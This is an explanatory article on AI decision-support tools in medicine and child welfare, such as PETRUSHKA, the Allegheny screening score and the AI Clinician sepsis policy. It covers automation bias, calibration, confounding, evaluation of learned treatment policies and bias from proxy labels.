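# AI decision support in clinical and social care: offering options, and the limits of social data

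## What do these tools do, and how does an option differ from a prescription?

AI decision support in health and social care is software that informs a practitioner's choice about a patient or a family and leaves the choice to the practitioner. Doctors, social workers and their managers use it to estimate risks, compare treatments and, more recently, draft notes and suggest next steps. Most of these programs are built from records of past cases. Developers look for patterns that link the facts on file at the start of a case to its outcome, and the software applies those patterns to the next person. The software may give the practitioner a number, a list of possible actions or one recommended action. An agency can also let it act without a practitioner's involvement. A program can do one of these jobs well and another badly, such as ranking families accurately by risk but offering no help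 with what to do for any of them.

### A prescription and a phone call

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from a team at the University of Oxford, helps a general practitioner and a patient with depression choose an antidepressant once they have agreed that she should start one. Doctors still choose among these drugs largely by trial and error, and many patients give up early because of side effects or because they feel no better. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. The patient enters her age, symptoms and earlier treatments, and can mark the side effects she would most like to avoid. The doctor adds other illnesses and medicines and can strike out unsuitable drugs. The software then picks three of the remaining drugs. A row of five dots shows how strongly it favours each one, and figures and bars give the estimated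 chance of five side effects. A drug's name appears once doctor and patient have selected it. The process takes three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026).

She and her doctor use PETRUSHKA after they have decided whether she should take a drug. Software could also be used earlier in her care, to identify people who may be depressed, or later, to flag a patient whose symptoms are getting worse, but PETRUSHKA does neither.

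The social care case begins with a call to the child protection hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. State law requires the county to investigate some allegations immediately. For the others, about three-quarters of referrals in 2017, the county may either investigate ("screen in") or dismiss the report ("screen out"). According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), a call screener notes the allegation, checks the names against the county's data warehouse and generates a score from 1 to 20 with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county has used since 2016. A supervisor then decides whether to investigate, using the call, the score and the screener's recommendation. The score draws on administrative data, meaning records that agencies keep to run services and that developers later reuse to train models. Here, the data are records of child welfare, jail,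 juvenile probation, mental health services and births. The county uses the tool only for this decision, and the investigator who visits the family never sees the score, so it cannot influence the finding of abuse or the choice to remove a child.

### From description to automatic action

*Machine learning in children's social care*, a presentation from the Alan Turing Institute, sorts such software into descriptive (it highlights patterns), predictive (it identifies possible outcomes) and prescriptive (it identifies a course of action). The prescriptive category is too broad to be much use here, because it would include both a program that lists three drugs and one that issues the prescription itself. Tools can be divided more finely by what the practitioner still has to decide.

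| Step | Depression | Hotline referral | Left to the practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A chart of past symptom scores | A summary of earlier referrals | What the pattern means and what to do about it |
| Prediction | The chance that she stops a given drug within eight weeks | A score from 1 to 20 | Whether the risk calls for action, and which action |
| Option list | Three drugs with their side effects | Investigation, an offer of services and no action, side by side | Which option to take, or whether to look beyond the list |
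| Single recommendation | The top drug alone | "Recommended screen out" | Whether to accept it |
| Automatic action | The software issues the prescription | The software closes the referral | Nothing at the time; at best a later correction |

PETRUSHKA lists options. The Allegheny tool gives a prediction for most referrals and something close to a single recommendation for the rest. Neither tool acts by itself. US regulators of medical software have also distinguished between programs that offer options and programs that give one answer.

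The screen layout can move a tool down this table without any change to the underlying model. In Allegheny County, as of April 2024, a score of 18 to 20 with a child under 16 in the household triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screener then sees that label instead of the number, and the form defaults to an investigation. A score of 1 to 12 in a household where every child is at least seven triggers a "low-risk protocol", which defaults to dismissal. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, call these defaults "nudges". A supervisor who overrides the high-risk default must justify it in writing. Under the 2019 rules, 24% of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol and 4% under a narrower low-risk one. The county made no recommendation for the remaining 72%, but the screener still saw the score on a bar that ran from green at 1 to red at 20, which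 makes a high score hard to read as neutral information.

Use is prescriptive, in a stricter sense than the presentation's, when the output determines the action, whether by rule or in practice. The Allegheny defaults are not prescriptive in this sense. In the tool's first full year, supervisors investigated only 63% of the referrals it flagged as "mandatory" screen-ins, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Still, a default makes one answer easier to give than the other. In interviews that the department summarises, some screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

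A ranked list also steers the doctor, though less strongly. A doctor with a full waiting room can just take the drug with the most dots, in which case the list of three works as a single recommendation. Omissions also limit the choice. PETRUSHKA covers only single antidepressants, so it never offers talking therapy or combinations of drugs. Some antidepressants are missing because their manufacturers declined to share trial data, which has nothing to do with the patient.

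The danger in all these designs is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. Thea Snow of the innovation charity Nesta gives a hypothetical example in Supporting Families' *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a British government blog post. A social worker hears that a child has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks, but the tool rates the child as low risk, and the social worker closes the case despite her misgivings. Practitioners can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a tool that is right. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones, but seldom changed a decision to match the score.

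Agencies hope for complementarity, where a person who has seen the system's output makes better decisions than either the person or the system would alone. Another of Snow's invented calls shows where the gain could come from. A child has missed a week of school and the tool rates the risk as low, but the social worker rings the mother, hears what sounds like an acute psychosis and escalates the case. She has information that the records lack. To achieve complementarity, she must overrule the tool in cases like this one and accept its rating when her hunch is less reliable, which is hard to do on a busy phone line.

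### How a model turns past cases into a score

Developers train a model on many past cases, each with a label, which is the recorded outcome the model should predict. In Allegheny County the label is removal from home within two years of the referral. For the 2019 version, Vaithianathan and colleagues took 45,801 records of children whom the county had investigated, each with 451 variables about the child, the family and the allegation. They fitted the model on 32,224 records and kept 13,577 to test it. The fitting procedure discarded variables that added little, leaving 126. The resulting formula weights these variables and adds them up into a risk score, which expresses how likely the outcome is for one child.

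Removal is a proxy label for serious abuse and neglect, which nobody records directly. The two are easily confused. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm, while the department's 2024 paper describes it as an estimate of the likelihood that a judge will remove the child.

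PETRUSHKA has to compare drugs, so its construction was more elaborate. Ostinelli and colleagues first predicted how a patient would do on fluoxetine, using the health records of 187,757 people in England who took it. They then added the differences between fluoxetine and the other drugs, which they estimated from randomised trials (for symptoms, 130 trials with about 40,000 participants). These differences are treatment effects, meaning the difference that one action makes compared with another. The Allegheny score contains no estimate of what an investigation would change.

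One test of a score is discrimination, its ability to rank people who will have the outcome above people who will not. The usual measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. If one child who was later removed and one who was not are picked at random, the AUC is the probability that the removed child had the higher score. Random scoring would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The 2019 Allegheny model reached 76%. The first version had seemed to reach 77% to 78%, until its developers noticed that siblings could be split between the training and test records, so that the test partly repeated families from the training data. The county's corrected figure for that version was 70%.

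A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the cases given a 20% chance have the outcome. A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives ten patients their chances of stopping a drug within eight weeks, from 90% down to 45% in steps of five points. Three patients stop, those given 90%, 85% and 75%. When each of these three is paired with each of the seven who carried on, the patient who stopped has the higher figure in 20 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUC of 95%. But the ten figures add up to 6.75 expected stoppers, more than twice the actual number.

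Now divide every figure by 2.25. They run from 40% to 20% and add up to exactly three, while the order, and with it the AUC, stays the same. A doctor who telephones every patient with a chance of 50% or more would make nine calls on the original figures and none on the corrected ones. (Ten patients are too few to check more than the total; a real test would compare predicted and observed rates at each level of risk.)

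The 1-to-20 score in Allegheny County ranks children by predicted risk and was never meant as a probability. Each point covers 5% of the children in past referrals, so a 20 means the top 5%, not twice the risk of a 10. A referral that names several children gets the highest of their scores. This helps to explain how 24% of referrals could fall under a protocol for the top three points, which cover only 15% of the children in past referrals.

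### The tools in use in 2026

Rule-based tools apply conditions that people wrote in advance. Prescribing software, for example, warns of an allergy listed on the patient's record. In child protection, the nearest equivalent is Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that caseworkers fill in by hand. About two-thirds of US states had a version of it in 2024. Some tools combine rules with a statistical model, as the Allegheny protocols do with simple rules about age and score.

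Risk scores are spreading in American child welfare. Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties have introduced systems like Allegheny's, and in May 2026 the federal government offered money for more (Administration for Children and Families, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, 2026). In August, Nebraska announced that it was one of ten jurisdictions to win grants (Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services, *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare*, 2026). In adult social care, sensors track sleep, falls or toilet visits and flag possible health problems. Lobont (2026), in *Clear the fog*, finds the evidence for AI in that sector piecemeal and says that nobody has a good picture of which providers use which tools.

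Treatment recommenders such as PETRUSHKA compare actions for one patient. Language models, which generate text, were introduced to social work mainly to take notes. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025), a review for England's social work regulator, describes one such tool, Magic Notes. It records a meeting, drafts the assessment and recommends follow-up actions for the social worker and a manager to check. By recommending actions, it goes beyond note-taking and starts to propose options. The reviewers judge AI useful for paperwork but not yet reliable for predicting risk or making decisions. Their conclusion predates the language models of 2026, and 95% of the peer-reviewed articles they reviewed came from health disciplines, so it is weak evidence about social work itself.

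### Why put options on the screen

One reason to offer options is that a doctor may not remember them all. Snow cites the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1940s that a person deciding alone faces more alternatives than anyone can explore, and so settles for one that seems good enough. PETRUSHKA's models cover sixteen antidepressants, so a doctor who usually prescribes two or three of them may see another on the screen that suits the patient better, and can still turn it down.

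Another is variation in decisions that nothing about the patient or family explains. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-risk referrals and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. The model supplied those risk levels, so the figures show disagreement with the model as much as inconsistency among screeners. The county's outside evaluators later found no sign that individual screeners had become more consistent after the tool was introduced, but with only 11 screeners to compare, they could have detected only a very large change. A common list of options might reduce this variation more than a score would, because everyone would at least see the same alternatives, but this remains a conjecture for child protection.

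The patient's wishes are a stronger reason to offer options in medicine. Two people with the same symptoms may reasonably choose different drugs if one dreads weight gain and the other insomnia, and a list lets each of them choose. PETRUSHKA uses these preferences when it ranks drugs, but only to adjust part of the score. In its first version, symptom relief, the chance of staying on the drug and side effects each carry a third of the weight, and the patient's answers only change how the side-effect third is divided. A patient who would accept a weaker drug to avoid a particular side effect has to tell the doctor.

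In the trial that followed, patients whose doctors used PETRUSHKA were around 40% less likely than patients in usual care to stop their drug within eight weeks, the University of Oxford reports. Because the comparison was with usual care, the result cannot separate the benefit of seeing three drugs from the benefit of a well-chosen first one. The trial's lead investigator, Andrea Cipriani, told ConsultantLive that people should not automatically trust any such tool, since its predictions may not hold for patients unlike those in the data it was built on, and that the decision has to be shared. A family reported to a hotline has less say. The Allegheny score draws on records and the allegation, and it has no field for what the parents or the child would want.

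## Why does a good prediction not settle what to do?

The Allegheny score estimates how likely a judge is to remove a child from home. A supervisor with one investigator free needs to know what would happen to the child with a visit and without one. A prediction can be very accurate and still contain no information about that difference.

### Two outcomes for each family, only one on record

Statisticians write the difference in symbols. Let Y be the outcome, here 1 if a family reaches crisis within a year and 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome if the family gets a support service, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. X stands for what the agency has on file, such as the children's ages and earlier referrals. The treatment effect for families with characteristics x is

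τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where E means "the average of" and the upright bar means "among families with". In words, τ(x) is the average change that the service makes to the outcome among families who look like this one on file. Because a crisis is a bad outcome, a helpful service has a negative τ. A value of −0.10 means ten fewer crises per hundred families.

Nobody can observe this difference for a single family. If the family gets the service, Y(1) happens and Y(0) never does. More records do not help, because we observe only one of the two outcomes for each new family. Developers of a risk score do not have this problem, because they can check the score against the recorded outcome of every past case. To estimate a treatment effect, they have to compare families who got the service with families who did not, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the two groups match.

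### How a useful service comes to look harmful

The match is usually poor because practitioners help the people who seem to need it. Suppose caseworkers sort 1,000 families by need and offer a service mainly to those with high need.

| | With the service | Without the service |
|---|---|---|
| High need (400 families) | 120 of 300 reach crisis (40%) | 50 of 100 reach crisis (50%) |
| Low need (600 families) | 5 of 100 reach crisis (5%) | 50 of 500 reach crisis (10%) |
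| All families | 125 of 400 reach crisis (31%) | 100 of 600 reach crisis (17%) |

Crisis is rarer with the service in both groups, but the bottom row makes the service appear to nearly double the risk. Three-quarters of the families with the service have high need, against one in six of the families without it, so the bottom row mostly compares high-need families with lower-need ones. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for the treatment (its "indication") also affects the outcome. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in hospitals. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so an analysis that ignores how sick they were can make the treatment appear to cause their deaths.

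The analyst can correct the estimate in this example by comparing families within each group and then combining the groups in their true proportions. The rates in the table imply that if all 1,000 families had the service, there would be 160 crises in the high-need group and 30 in the low-need group, or 190 in total. If none had it, there would be 200 and 60, or 260 in total. The service therefore prevents about 70 crises per 1,000 families, an average τ of −0.07.

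This works only if the need rating captures everything that influenced both the offer of the service and the chance of a crisis. If caseworkers favoured high-need mothers with a violent former partner but did not record this, the families they served were in more danger from the start, and the true benefit is larger than ten points. If they favoured parents who seemed keen to cooperate, the true benefit is smaller. The table would look the same in both cases. No statistical test can establish that the data include every such factor, as Gottesman and colleagues point out, so people who know the work have to judge whether anything important is missing.

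Past treatment also affects an ordinary risk score. A model trained on these records to predict crisis from need alone would give high-need families a risk of 42.5% (170 of 400). This is an average of their risk with the service (40%) and without it (50%), weighted by how many of them the agency helped. A manager who reads it as the risk without the service will underestimate that risk.

Rich Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known medical case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Their model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients who also had asthma a lower risk than patients who did not. The pattern was real, because doctors regarded asthma as dangerous in these patients and sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the score to pick patients for treatment at home would have picked people who were doing well only because of intensive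 care. The researchers could spot the problem because their model showed each variable's contribution separately, which many models do not.

### Highest risk or greatest benefit

In the table, the high-need families also gain more from the service, ten points compared with five, so an agency that ranked families by risk would serve the right ones first. Risk and benefit commonly rise together. For example, if a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, the people at highest risk gain the most, which is a good reason to offer cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with high predicted risk.

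Ranking families by risk can also produce a different order from ranking them by how much they would benefit. Suppose an agency has 100 places on a parenting programme and 200 families who might use them. In 100 of the families, a parent has a long-standing addiction, and the risk of crisis is 80% without the programme and 78% with it. In the other 100, the parents have recently separated, and the programme cuts the risk from 30% to 10%. The agency would prevent two crises if it ranked by risk and gave every place to the families with an addicted parent, but 20 if it ranked by benefit and gave the places to the separated parents.

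The families at 80% still need help, and addiction treatment might do far more for them than a parenting course. The score cannot show this because it does not compare services.

### Accurate, harmful and apparently successful

The usual checks an agency runs on a model after launch can miss such mistakes. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted chance of surviving six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now withholding treatment from the patients who would benefit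 more.

A model's measured accuracy can rise even when using it leads to more deaths. In an invented example, 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones all used to get radiotherapy, and 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived six months. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the slow group, but without it only 30 of the fast group survive. The new rule withholds it from the fast group, so 20 more patients die. The model's AUC rises from 60% to 70% (counting ties as half) because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened. A team that monitored the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

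Conversely, a model that helps patients can become less accurate. Suppose that before doctors used the model, nobody got a preventive drug, and 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients had heart attacks. Doctors now use the model to give the drug to the high-risk group, whose heart attacks fall to 20. The total drops from 50 to 30, but the AUC also drops, from 70% to 60%, because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. If the hospital withdrew the model because its accuracy had declined, the total would return to 50.

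Good calibration also does not show whether acting on a model's predictions helps patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated on past data and stays well calibrated once doctors act on it, using it has not changed outcomes. Either patients get the same treatment as before, or treatment has changed only for patients it does not affect. Worse calibration after launch therefore indicates that something has changed, but not whether patients are better or worse off.

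These proofs cover a deliberately simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic, where doctors previously treated either everyone or no one and now treat everyone above a cut-off. In real practice, treatment already varied between patients before any model arrived. Simulations with ordinary sizes of treatment effect did produce harmful models with a rising AUC. The paper also notes that doctors already use prognostic scores to spare some lung cancer patients futile treatment, but it reports no measured harm from those scores. For a real tool, it recommends a trial that randomly gives some practitioners access to the model and compares outcomes between patients whose practitioners have access and those whose practitioners don't.

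### The AI Clinician

If a risk score cannot choose a treatment, developers might try to learn the choice from patient records. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt. Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give and when. The team used reinforcement learning, a method for finding the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward.

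The researchers took 17,083 intensive care admissions from a Boston hospital and divided each into four-hour steps described by 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results. Software grouped similar steps into 750 "states". The actions were the 25 combinations of five dose levels of fluid and five of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if the patient had died. The researchers then counted how often each action in each state had led to each other state, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They used these counts to calculate which action had the highest expected reward in each state. The resulting set of rules, one action per state, is called a policy.

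No patient had been treated under this policy, so the team estimated its results from patients whom doctors had treated using their own judgment. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy recommends. For each decision, the analyst divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would choose it. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios over the stay, and the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards.

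Patients with similar histories can get very different weights. For example, a patient's stay might have two decisions. Doctors treating patients in the same state gave the recorded dose 50% of the time at the first decision and 20% of the time at the second. The policy recommends the recorded dose both times, and the team had adjusted it to pick its recommended action 99% of the time. The patient's weight is (0.99 ÷ 0.5) × (0.99 ÷ 0.2), or about 9.8. A second patient has the same history, except that her second dose, though equally common among doctors, is not the one the policy recommends. If the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, her weight is about 0.004, so the first patient counts roughly 2,400 times as much.

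On 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, the policy's median estimated value was 84.5 and the doctors' was 56.9. The policy would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

Both results are weaker than they look. Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, had built a similar sepsis policy from the same Boston database and used it to test the evaluation methods. Among 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the policy recommended throughout their stay. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps against 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients. The AI Clinician's 99% adjustment keeps the other patients in the calculation,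 but with weights as small as the one in the example.

In one version of the test, a policy of never treating anyone scored best. The only patients whose treatment matched it were those who had received neither drug, and they were less ill to begin with.

The link between matching doses and low mortality has a similar flaw. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and the recommended dose, and found the lowest mortality where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy of random doses and for one of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will seem to match the survivors. The AI Clinician's finding comes from the same kind of plot, so it adds little evidence for the system.

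Other tests showed how easily such a policy can go wrong. When the researchers reran a simple version with a different random starting point for grouping patients, its recommendations matched the original ones only about a quarter of the time. Learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, looked better. A tool with too few options to choose from can also give poor advice about the ones it has. A policy that could choose only whether to put a patient on a ventilator recommended ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had no other way to respond to a patient in trouble. The excess disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

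In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to Jeter and colleagues, critics who had also found that a no-drug policy seemed to outperform doctors. Komorowski's group agreed that the method evaluates such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that their own policy did not benefit from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

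This reply shows that the AI Clinician does not amount to a no-treatment policy, but not that the patients whose care happened to match its recommendations for a whole stay were typical. If one doctor in twenty would make a given choice, five such choices in a row would occur about once in three million cases, assuming the choices were independent. The authors wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to serve as a medical device. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a rebuilt version with similar estimated performance on patients held back from training. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the calculation, but doing so does not provide evidence that patients would live longer.

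A model can also perform well on average but give poor advice in hard cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) used weighted importance sampling to evaluate a newer model on 6,928 patients. Overall, the model's policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients for whom the reasonable treatments differed widely, it scored 1.43 points lower. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop relative to simpler cases was statistically significant. The team then tested the model's advice in an experiment with 228 physicians.

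Reviews published since 2025 describe many treatment policies but few tests at the bedside. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, lists one sepsis method with a survival rate of 97.81%, a figure calculated from old records. It notes that trials have not confirmed the estimated outcomes of another method. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, conclude that most work on individualized fluid strategies is still retrospective and serves to generate hypotheses. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, finds the same across intensive care, where researchers commonly train a policy on one or two databases and report its estimated value.

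Sepsis alarms, which warn of the illness but do not choose doses, have a little more evidence from live use. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, another review, cites a study of the TREWS alarm in which in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians determined which patients got the quick response, so confounding could explain some of the difference.

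### When data can support a recommendation

Developers can reply that the problem is the records, not the idea of learning treatments from data. Randomisation solves the central problem. Suppose the agency in the first example had drawn lots and given the service to half of the high-need families and half of the low-need ones. At the same crisis rates as in that example, 95 of the 500 families with the service would have reached crisis (19%), against 130 of the 500 without it (26%). A simple comparison now correctly shows that the service lowers the crisis rate by seven percentage points, and the analyst does not need to know which families had high need. Randomisation also deals with unrecorded factors, such as the violent former partner, because they are about as likely to occur in either group.

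PETRUSHKA's estimates of the differences between drugs come from randomised trials, so its recommendations have a much better causal basis than the AI Clinician's, provided that the patient resembles those in the trials.

Personal recommendations also need very large trials. Researchers need about four times as many people to detect a difference in a drug's effect between two halves of the participants, say men and women, as they need to detect an average effect of the same size. This is because each half gives a less precise estimate and the two errors add up. Few trials are large enough to show reliably which type of patient does better on which drug.

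Without a trial, researchers can sometimes estimate a treatment effect from records, under conditions that Zhao lists. "Consistency" means that the outcome observed in a patient is the one that belongs to the treatment she received, Y(1) if she was treated and Y(0) if she was not. "Positivity" means that patients of every relevant kind had some chance of each treatment. "Exchangeability" means that, after the analyst adjusts for the recorded facts, nothing else connects the choice of treatment with the outcome. In a sequence of decisions, this has to hold at every step. Researchers can check positivity in the data, but they have to argue for exchangeability from knowledge of how doctors decide, even if they use more sophisticated algorithms. The records must also be accurate, and a hospital database may show that a drug was ordered but not whether the patient received it.

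Given these limits, Gottesman and colleagues advise recommending only actions that doctors already take and staying close to current practice. They also suggest that a system offer several actions for each patient, each with its own level of confidence, and let the doctor choose. More past patients then match the policy, so its estimated value rests on more data. They add that, apart from this statistical benefit, it may be desirable for doctors to judge for themselves whether to adopt a suggestion.

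Even a policy backed by sound causal evidence needs testing in practice, since doctors may ignore it, misread it or follow it too late. Zhao proposes that developers first run a system silently alongside normal care, then let it give limited advice, and then run a controlled trial. For phone apps that send frequent prompts, researchers can randomise each prompt separately to learn quickly which ones work. The same design would be unethical for high-risk treatments.

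### A known effect still leaves a choice of values

Suppose that all this has succeeded and everyone agrees on the risks and the effects. The practitioner still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm. Let p be the probability that a person needs a treatment, in the sense that things will go badly without it. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who needs it, and H the harm of treating someone who does not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

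p > H / (H + B)

If the benefit is four times the harm (B = 4H), the threshold is H/5H, or 20%. If they are equal (B = H), it is H/2H, or 50%. Take 100 people who each have a 30% chance of needing the treatment. With B = 4H, treating them all brings 120H of benefit to the 30 who need it and 70H of harm to the 70 who don't, so they should have it. With B = H, the prediction is still 30%, but the benefit is only 30H and the harm is still 70H, so they should not.

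The p in this formula is the risk without treatment, which a score learned from past cases may not measure. If the threshold were 45%, the high-need families' score of 42.5% would put them below it, even though their true untreated risk is 50%.

B depends on the treatment effect. The support service averts one in five of the crises that high-need families would otherwise have, so B is a fifth of the value of an averted crisis. If a mother considers an averted crisis 20 times as important as the intrusion of a needless service, B = 4H and her threshold is 20%, so with a risk of 50% she should clearly accept. If another mother considers it five times as important, B = H and her threshold is 50%, so at the same risk she has no reason to prefer either course. Neither mother has made a factual mistake, and more data would not bring them into agreement.

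A tool that issues a single recommendation needs some such ratio inside it. The AI Clinician has it in its reward, which gave +100 for survival to 90 days whether the patient went home well or left hospital badly disabled. Komorowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that long-term survival is what matters to patients, and they cite trials in which treatment that improved blood pressure or oxygen levels led to more deaths. That is a fair argument against short-term targets, but a patient who fears disability more than death would still want a different reward. Zhao warns that a system rewarded for short hospital stays can learn to send people home too early. Zhao also argues that if small changes to the reward produce very different recommendations, researchers have a problem with the specification and cannot claim to have found the best policy.

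In child protection, the harm and benefit of an investigation fall on different people. A needless investigation burdens the parents as well as the child, while a missed one can leave the child in danger. When Allegheny County set its high-risk protocol to start at a score of 18, it also decided how many needless investigations to accept for each child protected, whether or not anyone stated the ratio.

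An adult who needs care can often decide for herself how to weigh the possible outcomes against each other. NICE, the body that writes guidelines for health and social care in England, tells social workers to consider good outcomes as well as bad ones, and to respect choices they think unwise if the person has the mental capacity to make them. A woman with this capacity may therefore turn down a place in a care home when she is predicted to have an 80% chance of a serious fall at home, even if the prediction is accurate.

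## What do records of social life measure?

In social care, an agency's files are often wrong about which families reached crisis, because a record of harm depends on what other people noticed, reported and decided, as well as on what happened to the child. The calculations so far did not account for these errors.

### From a phone call to a data point

Suppose a father in New York City hits his son. The city's Administration for Children's Services (ACS), which investigates child abuse, records the abuse only if somebody calls the state hotline, the hotline accepts the report, and an investigator finds enough evidence to call the allegation "substantiated". If any of these steps fails, the boy appears in the data as unharmed or does not appear at all.

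The records also include false reports. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reports that Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, is still in the database after two ACS investigations that she says both ended as unfounded. She blames an ex-boyfriend for one and a business partner for the other. Neglect is the hardest allegation to classify. ACS defines it to include a lack of adequate food, clothing or shelter, so investigators have to distinguish neglectful parents from those who are short of money. The news site Defector reports that in 2023, 75% of ACS cases alleged neglect alone and the agency found almost 80% of all cases unsubstantiated.

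People in New York report Black families to ACS, the city's child welfare agency, at seven times the rate of white families, and Black families are 13 times more likely to have a child removed. NYCLU, a civil liberties group, found that investigators are also more likely to conclude there is evidence of abuse or neglect when the reported parent is Black. These figures cannot show how much of the gap is prejudice. Poverty rates also differ between the groups, and poverty may both endanger children and attract reports. ACS attributes the variation in its data partly to real differences and partly to bias.

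### Predicting the bill instead of the illness

The Allegheny model uses removal from home as a proxy for maltreatment, but a judge may leave an abused child at home because nobody has noticed the abuse, or remove a child who hasn't been maltreated because the mother is in hospital and has no relative to help. A model trained on removals therefore learns what makes courts act along with what endangers children. Shion Guha, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, similarly argues in *Emerging Insights*, a webinar from the Scottish children's care centre CELCIS, that such models often learn how agencies intervene and miss the underlying harm.

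In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured the effects of a proxy label in a commercial program. American health systems use the program to find patients for "care management", which means extra nursing and appointments for people with complex illnesses. It predicts each patient's total medical costs for the next year. Cost was a reasonable label, since sick people usually cost more to treat and the program is partly meant to save money.

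The researchers obtained the scores, bills, diagnoses and laboratory results of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and compared Black and white patients who had the same score. The program looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But the program did not look fair when judged by health, because at the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and anaemia.

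Both results can hold because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. The program did not use race as a variable, but because it predicted costs accurately, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

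Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to see how many patients this affected. They replaced healthier white patients above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health, which can't be known in advance, so the researchers also tested what a developer could achieve. They trained three models on the same hospital's data with the same method, changing only the label the models were trained to predict.

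| Label | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

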